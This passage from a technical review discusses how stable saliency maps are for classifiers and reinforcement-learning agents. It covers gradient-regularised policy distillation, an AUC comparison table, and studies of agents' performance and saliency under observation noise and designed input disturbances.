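A researcher can also train a network whose gradients fluctuate less, instead of smoothing the maps. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on images altered to mislead them had much steadier gradients. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 36 times as high as for ordinary classifiers. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary classifiers' average must have been below 0.03. However, accuracy fell from 76% to 56% for one of the two network designs.

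Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, tried a related idea on agents. They first trained an agent in the usual way and computed its saliency maps with Greydanus and colleagues' blur, scoring each location by the change in the action probabilities. A second network then learned to copy the agent's decisions while keeping its gradients small wherever the blur map was dark. Its training loss was

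$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,M^{\text{blur}}_i \le \lambda} M^{\text{grad}}_i \;+\; \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}\big)$$

averaged over states. $M^{\text{blur}}$ is the old agent's blur map and $M^{\text{grad}}$ the new agent's gradient map, each scaled to a maximum of 1. The threshold $\lambda$ was 0.1, and the last term penalises differences between the two agents' action probabilities.

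The saliency maps were evaluated on 10,000 states of a grid game in which a red figure has to fetch a green object. Saliency should be high on the figure and the object, and low on empty tiles.

| Agent and method | Figure and target | Empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Original, blur | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| Original, guided backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
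| New agent, gradient | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The AUC is 1 if every relevant pixel scores higher than every irrelevant one, and 0.5 for random scores. The new agent's gradient maps are much cleaner than the original agent's, but their AUC is only slightly higher than that of the original agent's blur maps. Gradient maps have a clearer advantage in speed. In a driving simulator that produced an image every 0.05 seconds, a gradient map took 0.002 seconds to compute and a blur map took 0.97 seconds.

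Zero saliency on empty tiles is weak evidence that the new maps are more accurate, because the training penalised gradients in places like these. Blurring cannot show whether plain black tiles matter, so even if an agent used empty space, its blur map would be dark there and training would suppress the gradient. The new maps also describe a new network, which may reach the same decisions in a different way.

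The gradient score that Xing and colleagues use has a blind spot too. It is

$$\left|\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

With two actions, where $p$ is the probability of the first, this equals $|2p - 1|\cdot|\partial p/\partial x_i|$. It is zero when both actions are equally likely, even if a small change in the input would make one much more likely, so the penalty has no effect on the gradients at that point.

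The new agents withstood four kinds of designed attack much better than the originals in the grid game and the driving simulator. Copying the old agent without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so the penalty was responsible for most of the gain. Xing and colleagues measured performance in these tests, but not how much the saliency maps change under noise. Small gradients at the training states do not guarantee low curvature between them, so the maps may still be sensitive to noise. Computing $D_G$ for the old and new agents on the same noisy frames would show whether the new agents' maps change less.

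### Few measurements on agents

Systematic measurements of agents' saliency under observation noise are rare, and most robustness studies record only performance. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to trained agents' observations and measures their performance. *CDRL* (2026) also adds observation noise and measures win rates. When each action had a 5% chance of being disturbed, its baseline agent won 93% of games without observation noise, 54% at a noise level of 2 and 31% at a level of 10. Such results don't show whether the agent responded to the wrong inputs or misinterpreted the right ones.

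Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing how noise affects saliency, although they replace backgrounds with video instead of adding pixel noise. During training, they mask all but the pixels with the largest gradients, in both original and altered images, and require the masked image's Q-value to match the full image's. In their example maps, these agents still highlighted task-relevant regions on altered images, while agents from two earlier methods did not do so consistently. Because the training uses gradient maps, the examples suggest that saliency can be made more consistent, but they do not show how consistent it is in ordinary agents.

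The most direct comparison is in *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tests four Dreamer-type agents that learn to predict how a situation will develop and use the predictions to train their policy. Zhang and colleagues compare the agents' occlusion maps on a fixed frame before and after a designed change. This isolates the direct effect on the map, but one frame cannot show the average size of the effect.

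The main experiments, on 20 simulated control tasks, measure performance when the disturbance affects every frame, half of the sequence or only occasional frames. Early and frequent disturbances reduced performance the most. In agents with memory, an early disturbance can persist in the memory as well as change later states of the environment. Giving the agent a clean memory vector partway through a disturbed episode, without changing the state of the environment, would help separate the two effects.
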